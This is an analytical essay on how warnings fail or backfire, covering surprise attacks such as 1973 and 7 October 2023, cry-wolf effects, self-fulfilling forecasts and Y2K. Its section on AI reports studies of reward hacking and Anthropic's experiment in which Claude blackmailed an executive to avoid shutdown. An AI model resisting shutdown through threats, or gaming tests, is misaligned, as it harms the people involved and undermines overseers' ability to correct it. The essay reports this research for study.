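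Another paradox is that the riskier an attack seems, the less the defender expects it, which makes it less risky. James Wirtz, a scholar of intelligence, develops this idea in *Theory of Surprise*. A weak attacker can't win against an alert opponent, so it relies entirely on surprise. The stronger side judges the plan by how it would go against an alert army, finds it absurd, and stays unprepared.

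Wirtz (2024), in *Michael Handel, October 7, and The Theory of Surprise*, applies this to the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. According to press reports, Israeli intelligence had held a copy of the invasion plan for at least a year and dismissed it as unrealistic. Days before the attack, Israeli officers thought Hamas could break through the border barrier in a few places at most. About 4,000 attackers came through in some thirty places and killed about 1,200 people. Hamas kept its real plans off any line Israel might tap, while its members talked on tapped lines about not resuming hostilities. An attacker who knows how the defender makes forecasts can plant misleading evidence as well as read the forecasts.

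Handel's other paradoxes concern the people who receive warnings. A long quiet period hides preparations for war because everyone has grown used to peace. People question an agency less when it has often been right, so its eventual mistake does more damage. An agency that makes its warning system more sensitive misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms, and each new alert means less than the last. Zeira made a similar point with a parable that Gat retells. A red parrot predicts war every day and a blue parrot predicts peace. After thousands of days the blue parrot has been right every time, and anyone who judges by past accuracy will believe it.

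Handel argued that a vulnerable country in doubt should mobilise, even at great cost, and stay alert even if it has to mobilise often. It should also draw up detailed criteria for telling real alarms from false ones, such as how foreign advisers behave and whether more than one enemy is mobilising at once. October 1973 looked different from May on both criteria, because Soviet advisers' families were leaving and Egypt and Syria had both massed their armies. But Handel made his list after the war, when he knew which signs had mattered.

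### Has every surprise attack succeeded?

Gat goes further than Handel. He lists thirteen twentieth-century attempts to open a war with a surprise attack, among them the Japanese attacks on Russia in 1904 and on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the German invasion of the Soviet Union, Israel's own attacks on Egypt in 1956 and 1967, the Argentine landing in the Falklands and the Iraqi invasion of Kuwait. He says the list is complete and that every attempt succeeded. Psychologists and historians have blamed the defenders' failures on closed minds or groupthink, but Gat replies that the attacks succeeded every time even though these traits vary from one government to another.

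His own explanation is that defenders nearly always see the build-up and misread it. Some think it is a bluff, as American officials did in 1990 when Iraqi troops gathered on the Kuwaiti border. Others think it is an exercise, or that the other side is preparing to defend itself against them. In 1941 Stalin considered both the possibility that Germany was bluffing and the possibility that it feared a Soviet attack.

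Scholars had said much the same before. Ben-Zvi quoted the view that practically every attempt at strategic surprise succeeds, and criticised those who held it for neglecting what happens after a defender has understood the threat. Two of Gat's own cases support this criticism. Grabo (2002) recalls in *Anticipating Surprise* that American analysts correctly forecast both the North Korean invasion of 1950 and China's entry into the war later that year. A newcomer to intelligence work told them they couldn't have done a very good job, because no one had believed them.

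Gat reports often hearing the objection that an attacker who finds the other side prepared can call off the attack, which then never enters the record. Suppose governments planned 100 surprise attacks over the century. In 60 cases the target learned of the plan and went on alert, and the planners gave up. The other 40 attacks went ahead and succeeded. A historian who looked only at attacks would find 40 successes out of 40, although warning had worked 60 times. The record of surprise would also be perfect if warning had worked only five times.

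Gat answers that historians know the century's wars too well to have missed any failed attacks. He adds that, even if attackers can wait for a better moment, it is still astonishing that every decision to go ahead led to success. The first reply covers failed attacks but not attacks that were never launched, which leave at most a plan in an archive. The second restates the finding, which is what we would expect if attackers can check conditions before they strike.

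The objection is therefore logically sound. Gat's list can't show how often warning prevents an attack, because it leaves out every case in which warning might have done so. The spring of 1973 would be one of those cases if the usual Israeli version were true, but the list includes only the war that followed. Poland in December 1980 may be another. American officials, who had a spy on the Polish general staff, warned publicly that Soviet forces were ready to invade, and the invasion didn't happen. Historians still disagree about whether the warnings had any effect.

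The objection shows that many attacks may have been called off, but nobody has counted the cancelled attacks. If attackers often misread their targets, some should have run into an army on alert, but Gat found none that did. This suggests that attackers judge the moment well or that defenders seldom become ready. Thirteen cases are also too few to establish a law. If each attempt had only a 79 per cent chance of success, thirteen successes in a row would still happen about one time in twenty.

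Avner Barnea, an Israeli intelligence scholar, replied to Gat in March 2025 in *Strategic Surprise*, published by INSS, the Tel Aviv institute that had also published Gat. He gives examples of warnings that worked. The Mossad foresaw the fall of the Shah of Iran a year ahead, which gave Israel time to stockpile oil, and Israel's security service uncovered a Jewish extremist plot to blow up the al-Aqsa Mosque. He wants analysts to weigh the harm of a wrong assessment along with its probability, which might have led Israeli officers to order an alert in the early hours of 7 October. He also complains that Israeli agencies have resisted reform since 1973, while American and British ones have changed repeatedly.

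None of Barnea's successes involved a warning that stopped a surprise attack by a state, so they don't contradict Gat's list. Gat made this point in his response and added that no reform or method had ever changed the result. But he denied having called surprise nearly inevitable. He wrote that warning isn't all or nothing, and that without the partial warnings of 1973 the Golan would have fallen. This is a much more modest claim than the title of his article suggests. Neither Gat nor Barnea pursued the selection objection further, although the value of warning depends on it.

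### Judging the warning apart from the outcome

In *Beyond the Binary* (2025), Nikki Ikani tries to judge warnings without relying on what happened next. She separates the analysis (whether people judged the threat accurately and in time), the process (whether the warning reached those who could act) and the politics (whether they took it seriously), and grades each on a five-step scale from complete failure to full success. A warning succeeds fully if decision-makers receive it in time, understand it, accept it and consider what to do, even if they don't prevent the event. She also quotes a remark from 1994 that "most successful warnings appear to be false alarms", because they leave time to avert the threat.

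Judging the parts of a warning separately is a real improvement for cases like El Fasher, where the analysis was good and the politics failed. It helps less with May 1973. The process worked, because Marwan's reports reached Meir, and the politics worked, because Dayan and Elazar acted on the reports in spite of Zeira. But the analysis remains in doubt, because grading it depends on whether Egypt was going to attack, and nobody can settle that.

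Ikani's example of full success is the American warning of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. From the autumn of 2021, American and British officials released intelligence that they would normally have kept secret. According to The Cipher Brief, the director of the CIA also flew to Moscow to tell the Russian government what Washington knew. The officials hoped to deter the attack. In case they couldn't, they also wanted to persuade doubtful allies, give Ukraine time to prepare and spoil any pretext that Russia might invent. In January the British government named a Ukrainian politician whom it said Moscow was considering as head of a puppet government. In February the Americans described a Russian plan to film a fake Ukrainian atrocity.

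Newspapers reported 16 February as the likely date of a Russian invasion. On 15 February, Russia announced that some of its troops were going home, and its foreign ministry spokeswoman mockingly declared that Western war propaganda had failed. No invasion came on the 16th, and for eight days the warning looked to many people like a false alarm. Russia invaded on 24 February. Gat treats the case as an exception among strategic surprises and suspects that the Americans had a source high in the Russian leadership.

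The warnings did change some things. Britain sent Ukraine about 2,000 anti-tank missiles in January, Western governments had sanctions ready, and the Russian claims of Ukrainian aggression persuaded few people abroad. But Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, complained that the alarm was damaging the economy and did not order a general mobilisation until the invasion had begun. The French and German governments were also unconvinced. Ikani notes that the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the Russians invaded and had to leave by road.

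The warnings failed to stop the invasion, probably because it didn't depend on surprise. Russian leaders expected to win within days with or without surprise, and President Biden had already ruled out sending American troops. Publicity can deter an attacker who needs an unprepared victim, as Marwan thought Sadat did, but it does little to deter one who believes he will win anyway. A government that prepares for an attack can also frighten its opponent into launching one, which is why Israel hesitated to move its tanks forward on the morning of 6 October 1973.

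### Crying wolf

Intelligence officers fear that every warning without an attack weakens the next one. Wirtz defines the cry-wolf syndrome as the way repeated false warnings make an audience less responsive to later ones. The events of 1973 seem to support this, but the evidence from governments is thin. Ikani attributes French and German doubts in 2022 to American mistakes about Iraq's weapons two decades earlier and about the fall of Kabul in 2021. Iraq was a false alarm, but in Kabul the Americans failed to foresee how soon the city would fall, so their allies were reacting to both a false alarm and a missed danger.

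Tornado warnings provide better data, because American forecasters issue thousands of them and about three in four are not followed by a tornado. Warnings can't prevent tornadoes, so a warning with no tornado is always a false alarm. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornado casualties in areas with different false alarm rates. After allowing for other differences between the storms and places, they found that a false alarm rate one standard deviation higher (a common measure of spread) was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths and 14 to 32 per cent more injuries.

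Survey results conflict on whether people behave this way. For a study published in 2015, Joseph Trainor and colleagues surveyed 804 residents of tornado-prone areas and found that those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter. A 2019 study of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, by JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto, found no such link. People who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter.

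Both surveys found that people had little idea of the true false-alarm rate where they lived. It is hard to see how a rate people don't know could make them less likely to respond, unless it affects them through others, such as local broadcasters who stop sounding urgent. Simmons and Sutter measured deaths rather than what people say they do, which is a strength, but places with many false alarms may differ in ways they couldn't measure. The effect is probably real in some places and modest on average, and even the highest estimate falls well short of the fable, in which the villagers stop coming altogether.

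A cabinet may stop heeding warnings after false alarms more readily than a town does. Its members hear warnings from the same few people, remember who was wrong and bear a far greater burden for each mistake. A family that goes down to the cellar needlessly loses half an hour, while Israel could not have kept its reserves mobilised all through 1973. But this burden can't explain every failure to respond. In the early hours of 7 October 2023, Israeli commanders, who believed that Hamas was deterred, had signs of unusual activity in Gaza but did not order even the standard alert at dawn, which would have taken almost no effort.

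## Warnings that make the danger more likely

In May 1967 Soviet officials told Egypt that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border and was about to attack. The report was false. Egypt's chief of staff went to Syria to check and found no sign of a build-up. President Gamal Abdel Nasser sent his army into Sinai anyway, told the UN peacekeepers there to leave and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Israel attacked Egypt on 5 June, and by 10 June it had taken the Golan Heights from Syria.

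The Soviet warning was wrong at the time, but the reaction to it helped bring on the war. Someone who knew only about the warning and the war would therefore think that Soviet intelligence had done well. Israeli leaders had threatened Syria that spring, so some kind of attack might have come without the warning, and historians disagree about how far Nasser believed it.

If a warning can provoke war, a war that follows it is weaker evidence that the forecaster was right. Suppose a forecaster warns of war, and we think it equally likely that she has correctly identified a country with a 60 per cent risk of war or misjudged one with a 10 per cent risk. If her warning has no effect, war is six times as likely in the dangerous country, so an outbreak should make us 86 per cent sure that she was right. But suppose the warning frightens people into fighting in a third of the cases that would otherwise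 have stayed peaceful. The risk is then 73 per cent if she was right and 40 per cent if she was wrong, so an outbreak should make us only 65 per cent sure. The warning's effect also makes her forecast look more accurate. If she published 60 per cent for the safer country, her estimate was 50 points too high when she wrote it but only 20 points too high once people had reacted.

### Precautions that look like an attack

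The political scientist John Herz named the best-known mechanism, the *security dilemma*, in 1950. A government that feels threatened buys weapons or moves troops to protect itself. Its neighbour can't see its intentions, and most weapons useful for defence can also be used to attack, so the neighbour arms or moves troops too. Both end up more afraid, although neither wanted a war.

A forecast can help cause the conflict it predicts. In an essay on the ethics of conflict forecasting, the political scientist Idean Salehyan imagines that somebody predicts a North Korean strike and that South Korean, Japanese and American warships go on alert. North Korea and China would probably see the alert as a provocation and take measures of their own, and a mistake on either side could then start a war. He also asks how sure a government would have to be before it struck first. A government that struck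 at an 80 per cent chance of attack would start a war that might otherwise not have happened.

The Scientific American blog post *Are predictions of endless war self-fulfilling?* describes a military historian and former army officer who said nothing could convince him that another world war was impossible. It raises the broader concern that leaders who think this way keep their countries armed and distrustful, and are quicker to strike first, as Japan did in 1941 and the United States did in Iraq in 2003. A published forecast of civil war might also make the fighting start sooner, because one faction would try to win before the other was ready.

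These are arguments, and Salehyan's example is hypothetical. Researchers have studied the related question of whether disputes are more likely to end in war when the two sides are already arming against each other. In 1979 Michael Wallace reported that 23 of 28 serious disputes between major powers that followed an arms race ended in war, compared with 3 of the 71 that didn't follow one. Paul Diehl recoded the cases in 1983 and found a far weaker link. Even Wallace's figures can't show that arming caused the wars, because governments also arm when they correctly expect one. The studies also don't separate arming that followed a warning from arming for other reasons.

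### Investors and police

A warning can also weaken a country by frightening investors. If they move their money out, the currency falls, businesses close and the government has less to spend on wages, food subsidies and the army. In early 2022, President Zelensky complained that talk of invasion was hurting Ukraine's economy, which was an early stage of this process.

Economists have measured parts of the process separately. In 2003 Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal found that after the separatist group ETA declared a ceasefire in 1998, shares of companies with much of their business in the Basque Country did better than others while the truce looked credible and worse when it ended. This shows that investors respond to the violence they expect. There is also some evidence that money affects violence. Mueller and his colleagues found that countries had 9 per cent fewer deaths after a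 large unexpected improvement in their budgets. Neither study involved a published forecast of conflict. A forecast's own effect is hard to isolate, because investors read the same newspapers that forecasters feed into their models. It would probably be largest in countries that have long been at peace, where a warning is new information and is also most likely to be a false alarm.

Governments may answer a forecast of unrest by arresting opposition leaders and banning rallies, which can persuade moderate opponents that only force will work. Governments do act against trouble they only expect. In 2014 Nathan Danneman and Emily Ritter found that governments repress their own citizens more when a neighbouring country has a civil war, even if there is little unrest at home.

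A study of the Vietnam War comes closest to measuring a self-fulfilling warning. American military computers turned reports on each hamlet into a security score, then rounded it to one of five grades. Planners saw only the grade, and hamlets with worse grades were more likely to be bombed, so two hamlets with nearly identical scores could be treated differently. Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin compared such hamlets in 2018 and found that bombing strengthened the communist insurgency, which means a worse grade helped to make a hamlet less secure. However, the grade described current conditions and was not a forecast, and bombing is far more violent than other responses to a warning, such as arresting protesters. Force also doesn't always strengthen an insurgency. Jason Lyall found in 2009 that insurgent attacks from Chechen villages fell by about a quarter, relative to similar villages, after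 Russian troops shelled them.

Even a tiny effect of this kind could cancel the benefit of a public warning system. On the modest assumptions used earlier, that somebody acts on one warning in five and halves the risk, governments avert about one war for every 100 warnings. If publishing the warnings raised the risk in each country by one percentage point, it would cause about one extra war per 100 warnings. Researchers could hardly detect this, because they would need more than 12,000 published warnings and as many unpublished ones to distinguish a risk of 8 per cent from one of 9 by the usual statistical standards. A model like Mueller and Rauh's gives about 40 warnings a year, so the study would take about 600 years.

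### Warnings and the race to build AI

Warning that AI could destroy humanity also implies that it could become extremely powerful, which makes some people want to build it. The usual example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has argued for two decades that a superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. On 3 February 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in a post reprinted by the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023) that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do most of what people can. Altman added that Yudkowsky had helped the AI company DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

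Altman was needling a critic, and Yudkowsky regards the founding of OpenAI as a disaster. But other accounts support parts of the remark. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* also credits Yudkowsky with helping to introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder, the investor Peter Thiel. *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) traces Thiel's early AI investments partly to Yudkowsky's influence. Hagey also recalls that Yudkowsky at first wanted to hasten superhuman AI, so some of the people he inspired may have picked up his early enthusiasm rather than his later fear.

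The best evidence about OpenAI is an email Altman sent Elon Musk in May 2015, which became public through their later legal dispute. Altman wrote that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and that it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. Concern about the danger was thus one reason for starting another company to build AI.

Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, makes the fullest case that this was a pattern. Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference, and months later they helped found OpenAI. In 2017 a foundation worried about AI risk directed $30 million to OpenAI. A group later left OpenAI, citing safety, and founded Anthropic, which became another leading AI company. Landau-Taylor recalls asking two leaders of the movement in 2013 whether their campaign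 might speed up the research they feared, and both thinking it entirely plausible.

But none of this shows that AI would have arrived much later without the warnings. Google had its own deep-learning group by 2011, and in 2017 its researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, the blogger henryaj points out that people worried about AI helped to invent the training method that made chatbots useful and to show that bigger models would reliably be better. He doubts that anyone else was ready to spend millions of dollars on such models, but he concedes that nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. The warnings clearly influenced who founded the companies. They may also have brought large language models forward by months or years, but that is much harder to establish.

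Landau-Taylor also predicted that if activists convinced the American government that AI was the key to the future, it would build AI for military purposes rather than halt it. An official commission on China had already recommended in November 2024 that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. In 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to let the Pentagon use the company's AI for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones without a human in the loop, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a contract with OpenAI instead. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus says he thinks alarmists contributed to this because their exaggerated claims made Hegseth more eager for AI.

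Marcus cites no official who wanted AI because of the warnings, and his argument relies on AI being much less capable than the alarmists said. AI's abilities have grown so fast that a defence ministry would want it even without the warnings. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. He dismissed the warnings and still wanted to race, which suggests that governments have other reasons to compete.

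A more cynical version of the charge is that companies talk about extinction to advertise their products. The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian MPs that this was demonstrably false, because the concerns are decades older than OpenAI and Anthropic, according to openparliament.ca. He acknowledged that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate. The age of the concerns shows that these companies didn't invent them, but executives could still repeat them because they are useful to the company.

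### What models learn from text about dangerous AI

Warnings about AI can also end up in an AI's training data. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a large collection of text, much of it from the internet. This stage is called *pretraining*, and *post-training* then turns the model into an assistant. If the text about AI mostly describes systems that lie and seize power, a model continuing a conversation as an AI assistant may predict that the assistant will lie. This hypothesis is called *self-fulfilling misalignment*, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended.

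In January 2025 Anthropic researchers gave models invented documents about reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a test instead of doing the task. A model that read that Claude, Anthropic's AI, often does this became more inclined to do it, and one that read the opposite became less inclined. Ordinary post-training removed the worst behaviour. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a later Anthropic experiment on models that had learned reward hacking and then begun to misbehave in other ways. The other misbehaviour disappeared when documents taught the models not to associate reward hacking with being bad.

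Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the hypothesis more directly in *Alignment Pretraining* by training several models from scratch. The models were small by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. Each read about 550 billion tokens, or pieces of words. One model read ordinary web text. Another read web text from which the researchers had removed material about AI and sinister non-human intelligences, about 9 per cent of the total. Two more read ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems faced a serious choice. The AI systems behaved badly in the documents for one model and well in those for the other.

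The researchers then asked each model to choose between two actions in thousands of imagined situations, such as designing its own successor. An AI wrote these questions from articles and textbooks on AI safety. The invented documents covered the situations in the article questions but not those in the textbook questions. The table shows how often the models chose the harmful action before any post-training.

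| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Removing the text about AI eliminated about a third of the harmful answers to the article questions and nearly half of those to the textbook questions, so most of the problem had some other source. Adding bad examples made little difference, and none on the textbook questions. Adding good examples had by far the largest effect, and the effect lasted through post-training. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the post-trained model that had been given good examples chose the harmful action 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the ordinary model. The model trained on bad examples also did better than the ordinary one after post-training, perhaps because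 it is easier to train a model out of behaviour it already recognises. Bad examples did lasting harm only when the researchers added them late in training.

This is good evidence that what a model reads about AI affects its answers, but weak evidence about warnings in particular. The filter removed science fiction villains as well as serious papers on risk, so either could have caused the effect. The researchers trained each model only once, and choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well through a long task.

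OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, tested the same documents on a larger model, about the size of o4-mini. After pretraining, the researchers added 230,000 documents showing good or bad AI behaviour, then gave the model reasoning training but no safety training. On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the models still ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. In more realistic conversations, the models trained on good and bad examples showed no consistent difference, and on most tests both did at least as well as a model trained on neither. On tests where the model acted on its own, such as impossible coding tasks that encourage cheating, all three had similar average scores. The researchers suggest that any discussion of misbehaviour may help a model recognise it. They caution that they tried only one set of documents, and perhaps too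 few.

Anthropic has nevertheless blamed such text for a well-known case of blackmail by its own models. In a 2025 experiment, Claude managed the email of a fictional company and learned that it would be shut down and that an executive was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the company kept it running. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports a blackmail rate of up to 96 per cent for Claude Opus 4. In May 2026 Anthropic attributed the behaviour to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Musk asked, "So it was Yud's fault?", meaning Yudkowsky, and then added "Maybe me too" (Rogelberg, 2026, *'Maybe me too'*).

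The research behind Anthropic's statement is more cautious. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concludes that safety training had not covered situations in which the model acts on its own, so Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining and treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story. In a similar test, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Training on invented documents about Anthropic's principles and stories of admirable AI cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, though neither dealt with blackmail. The researchers think the model most likely learned its expectations from science fiction, but they didn't test the effect of removing dark stories, so the cause remains uncertain.

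Why Claude blackmailed the executive matters for judging Yudkowsky's warning. He argues that almost any capable AI will resist being shut down, because it can't achieve its goal once it is off. If Claude was imitating fictional villains, it did what he predicted but not for the reason he gave, though the behaviour would be no less dangerous. Historians can't replay May 1967 without the Soviet report, but AI researchers can test possible causes by experiment. Tice and colleagues trained the same kind of model with and without text about AI, using about 20,000 hours on a single advanced chip for each model.

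Later training may undo what a model learns from documents. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested models of up to 110 billion parameters on an invented job, choosing ships for trading voyages. They trained one model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules even when another ship is cheaper, then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. In a second run, the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit, and the figure fell to 13 per cent, although the model still endorsed the charter when asked about it.

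The documents in that experiment had nothing to do with dangerous AI, but the result also applies to stories about AI. Frightening stories may matter less than people fear if later training rewards good behaviour, and stories about well-behaved AI may not help much if later training accidentally rewards something else. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of their documents survived further training, but this later training also aimed at harmless behaviour.

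### The cost of silence

Staying silent for fear that a warning will do harm has drawbacks too. A commenter on the forum post *The toxoplasma of AGI doom and capabilities* argues that market forces would eventually produce AGI anyway, so the choice is whether anyone warns about it first, even if the warning speeds it up.

This reply is strong if the acceleration was small. Suppose a faster race raised the chance of catastrophe from 20 to 25 per cent. The research, laws and caution that the same warnings inspired would have to remove a fifth of the risk to make up for it. Nobody has measured either effect, and some work contributes to both. The training method that made chatbots useful, for example, began as safety research.

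The case for silence is weaker when the worry is that models will learn from the warnings, because developers choose the training data. Tice and colleagues found that adding examples of AI behaving well worked much better than removing text about AI. Many of those examples describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it, so they still discuss the danger. But Tice and colleagues see a case for filtering out some material, such as detailed accounts of how people monitor a model's reasoning. Developers can leave that out of the training data while people can still read it online.

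## Telling a prevented disaster from a false alarm

Evidence other than the outcome can sometimes show whether people prevented a disaster, and there is plenty of such evidence for the year 2000 computer problem (Y2K). In the 1990s, experts warned that computers worldwide might fail when the date changed to 1 January 2000. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and the day passed with little disruption. People still disagree about whether the repairs were the reason.

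### The two-digit year

Programmers in the 1960s saved expensive memory by storing only the last two digits of each year. *New Initials, Old Issues* (Loeb, 2026) explains the fault with the example of a person born in 1950. In 1999 a computer could find her age by subtracting 50 from 99, but in 2000 it would subtract 50 from 00 and get −50. A program might ignore that result, save it or stop, and nobody could easily tell beforehand which it would do. The practice outlasted the shortage of memory because American standards for exchanging data, issued in 1968 and 1971, used two-digit years.

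Loeb traces the first published warning to the American computer scientist Robert Bemer. In 1971 Bemer advised "extreme caution" with two-digit years, and in 1979 he wrote that programs might fail in 2000. Few people listened. In *The Millennium Bug*, Anderson (1999) recalls working in 1986 for a bank that was replacing its main accounting system with software that also stored years as two digits. His boss pointed out that the new system would begin to fail in 1999. The bank refused to reconsider, his boss resigned, and the bank eventually spent a fortune on repairs.

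By the time governments took up the Y2K problem, in the second half of the 1990s, no cheap solution was left. Engineers had to list every system, test it, and repair or replace it. Widening every year to four digits was the cleanest repair and the most expensive. Making programs read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and higher numbers as years in the 1900s, cost less but only postponed the fault. Many companies barely knew what systems they had. In *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, Thomas (2017) describes addressing 60 computing directors from one large British group, none of whom was confident of rebuilding the key programs without adding new errors.

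Nobody knows how much the Y2K preparations cost. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the World Bank funded and the UN sponsored, estimated worldwide private spending at 200 billion dollars. Other estimates reach 500 billion, about 1.5 per cent of a year's world output at the time. None of these estimates is well supported, and some of the money paid for equipment that firms would soon have bought anyway.

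### Two accounts of a quiet day

Martyn Thomas, who led Deloitte's international work on Y2K, thinks the repairs prevented serious harm. Engineers discovered in time that Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. BP's managers told their consultants that one fault found on the company's oil platforms justified the entire programme. The US Coast Guard found errors that would have cost ships their steering, and Visa found that a tenth of its card machines rejected cards expiring after 1999. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem concluded in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) that the American effort was justified and the spending necessary. Reviews like this came from people who had run or overseen the repairs and had reason to call them a success, but the faults were still real.

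John Quiggin, an Australian economist, was one of the few newspaper commentators to doubt the Y2K warnings before 2000. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2004) accepts that the fault existed but argues that software has always had many faults and that people know how to live with them. Quiggin says date calculations go wrong so often that competent designers avoid relying on them, and that systems that must not stop have independent backups. He thinks most organisations should have waited and repaired whatever broke, a policy called "fix on failure", and kept the expensive checks for a few critical systems. His main evidence is that countries and small firms that did little to prepare had about as few problems as those that did a lot.

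Quiggin also explains how so many people could have overspent without anyone lying. A manager who proposed waiting would get little credit for the savings but would be blamed, and perhaps sued, if anything broke. A manager who repaired everything ran no such risk, because if nothing happened, people could credit the repairs. In January 2000, Stephen Horn, who chaired the House subcommittee on the problem, argued that private spending proved the government's money was well spent, because company boards would not permit waste (Computerworld, *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K*, 2000). Quiggin's account weakens this argument, because boards would have had good reasons of their own to permit waste.

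Thomas and Quiggin agree about most of what happened on 1 January 2000, so their dispute depends on other evidence. Four tests can help tell a prevented disaster from a false alarm, in this case and in others.

| Test | After an averted disaster we should find | After a false alarm we should find |
|---|---|---|
| Is the mechanism demonstrated? | Harm when somebody triggers the fault on purpose | No harm, or none that matters |
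| Did those who acted less suffer more? | Yes, once we allow for other differences | No |
| Were there partial failures? | Damage where the response was late or incomplete | Trivial damage or none |
| Can a validated model simulate the world without action? | The disaster occurs in the simulation | The simulation looks much like what happened |

A validated model has reproduced past observations, which gives us some reason to trust its estimates of what nobody could observe.

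### Setting the clocks forward

Engineers tested for the fault before 2000 by setting computers' clocks forward, and the tests showed that it was real and could stop a factory. When Chrysler did this at an assembly plant in 1997, the security system shut down and let nobody in or out, and the employee time clocks failed. Thomas reports that when a Swedish nuclear operator tried the same thing in 1998, the computers couldn't recognise the date and shut down the reactor.

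The year 2000 fault was also far rarer than people had feared, especially in the small processors embedded in equipment such as lifts and pumps. In late 1998 and early 1999 experts expected 2 to 3 per cent of these chips to fail. According to the Senate Special Committee, analysis of tests in the last months of 1999 put the rate at 0.001 per cent. If there were seven billion embedded systems in the world, a British government estimate for 1996, the earlier rate would mean at least 140 million failures and the later one 70,000. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 83 used dates and three of those had a fault. Kraft would still have had to stop a production line for any of the three, because it couldn't sell food that might be undercooked.

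Anderson, by then a computer scientist at Cambridge, helped to run the university's survey, which covered more than a hundred departments and about thirty colleges. Most systems were fine. The university had to replace some, including laboratory counters, two door-entry systems and three burglar alarms, but he judged that none of the faults would have done serious damage if ignored. A broken door-entry system, for example, can be replaced with an ordinary lock and keys. The survey also found major equipment, such as scanners, that would have failed if the manufacturers hadn't sent corrected software. Anderson leaves this group aside because the corrections came anyway. The survey is therefore good evidence that Cambridge's own effort achieved little, but not that the university would have been safe if nobody anywhere had repaired anything.

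He published these findings on 11 December 1999, so they didn't benefit from hindsight. In July 1998 he had put the chance of serious national disruption at about 5 per cent, of lesser disruption at 15 per cent, of trouble caused by failures abroad at 60 per cent and of no measurable damage at 20 per cent. He changed his mind because he inspected the systems. In 1996 he had bought a country house partly in case the bug caused chaos, but by December 1999 its well had broken and he was unsure whether he would bother to fix it.

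### Countries that did less

Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and a British business group advised travellers to avoid Italy around the new year. Most of Eastern Europe did almost nothing to prepare. Neither suffered serious trouble, and Quiggin takes this as strong evidence that most of the Y2K spending elsewhere was wasted.

Countries that spent less also had less to repair. Thomas quotes estimates that in 1999 the United States spent 34 billion dollars, almost fourteen times Italy's 2.5 billion. Per telephone line, a rough measure of how much technology a country used, it spent only about twice as much, 195 dollars to Italy's 97. Italy therefore prepared a good deal, though less than the United States. Quiggin answers that Italian offices were full of computers, and that the countries with the oldest machines should have had the most two-digit dates and the worst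 failures. This is a fair point about Italy, but it is less convincing for places where clerks and engineers could easily go back to working by hand.

Late starters also paid much less for the same work. In 1996 it cost one or two dollars to repair a line of program code, and experts expected the price to pass four dollars by 1998. It fell to a few cents because programmers had written tools that automated most of the work. The gap in spending between early and late starters is therefore larger than the gap in how much they repaired. The senators also concluded that they had underestimated how much repair went on abroad in the last two months of 1999. Many organisations in other countries had turned their computers' clocks back, which hid the fault for a while.

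The most serious problem with the comparison is that countries shared their repairs. *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*, a press report from the time, describes how Motorola helped its Asian suppliers find faults and paid for extra support for paging and radio networks in Italy. Suppose Italy and the United States used the same products, which contained 100 dangerous faults, and American firms got the manufacturers to correct 90 of them. The Americans then repaired the other 10 at home, while the Italians repaired 5. Italy would have five failures and the United States none, so an observer would conclude that the American effort had prevented five, even though both countries would have had 100 without any repairs.

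Quiggin calls this "piggybacking" and has two replies. The first is that it doesn't fit the official story, in which engineers had to check a vast number of devices one by one. But much of that checking was to find out which models had the fault, and once someone had published the answer, others didn't need to repeat the work. His second reply, which is much stronger, is to ask why Australia didn't do what Italy did. Waiting was probably good policy for a country of Australia's size, but it could not have been good policy for everyone, because the late starters relied on work others had already done.

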